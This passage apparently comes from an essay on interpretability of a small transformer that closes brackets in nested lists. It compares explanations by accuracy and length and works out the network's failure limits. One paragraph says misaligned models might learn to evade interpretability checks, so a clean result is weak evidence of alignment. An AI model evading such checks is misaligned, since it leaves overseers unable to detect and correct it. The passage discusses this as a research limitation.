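The weights are the most accurate of the three accounts. They are also the most fruitful, because anyone can run the network on a new list. The first account is the simplest, but it is wrong about long nested lists. The second is the best explanation, even though it doesn't rank first on any of these criteria.

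Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine accuracy and simplicity in one score:

log₂ P(data | E) − length of E in bits

They call an explanation hard to vary if no small change would raise this score. Suppose each account includes its own error rate. Over 1,000 lists, the first account loses 242 bits for its errors and 100 for its length, for a score of −342. The second loses 81 and 150, for a score of −231. The weights score −1,000,000. The second account scores highest, and the first isn't hard to vary, because replacing its detector with an average raises its score.

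With only 100 lists, though, the first account scores −124 and the second −158. This is reasonable because four mistakes in 100 are weak evidence for a more complicated mechanism. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but using it still requires judgement, because the result also depends on how length is measured and there is no neutral way to measure it.

### Standards for different purposes

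A programmer whose editor uses this network may only want her lists to close properly. Once she knows that long nested lists cause the fault, she can add a few lines of ordinary code to count the brackets, without knowing about the averaging. She still needs to check that her fix works and breaks nothing else, which is also the right test for a steering vector.

Someone who has to guarantee that the network is safe to use needs more. Suppose, to simplify, that the network writes two brackets exactly when the average is above 0.08. A nested list of n tokens with two open brackets has an average of 2/n, so the network closes it correctly only up to 24 tokens. A simple list has one open bracket and an average of 1/n, so the network wrongly adds a second bracket if the list has 12 tokens or fewer. Someone who knows the mechanism can work out these limits, including the mistake on short lists,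 which a programmer who had complained only about long lists might never have looked for. But the mechanism supports a guarantee only if nothing else in the network affects the answer.

Nobody can yet rule out misalignment in large models. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as saying that interpretability may demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Suppose 10% of models are misaligned, and a method correctly flags 60% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. A flag raises the probability that a model is misaligned from 10% to 57%, which is ample reason to investigate. A clean result lowers it only to about 4.5%, which is far too high to certify that the model is aligned. If misaligned models can learn to avoid the method, a clean result is even weaker evidence.

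A scientist might instead ask why a network would count brackets by averaging. Part of the answer is the transformer's design. The shares in an attention head add up to 1, so a head that spreads its attention evenly computes an average, and each bracket counts for less as the text gets longer. The same reasoning applies to other transformers that count this way, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that ordinary networks also failed on long lists. This explanation wouldn't help the programmer much, and it doesn't give the exact length at which her network fails. But it connects mistakes in different networks and suggests an experiment. If researchers retrained the network with a head that adds up the signals without dividing by the length of the text, it should no longer have trouble with long lists.
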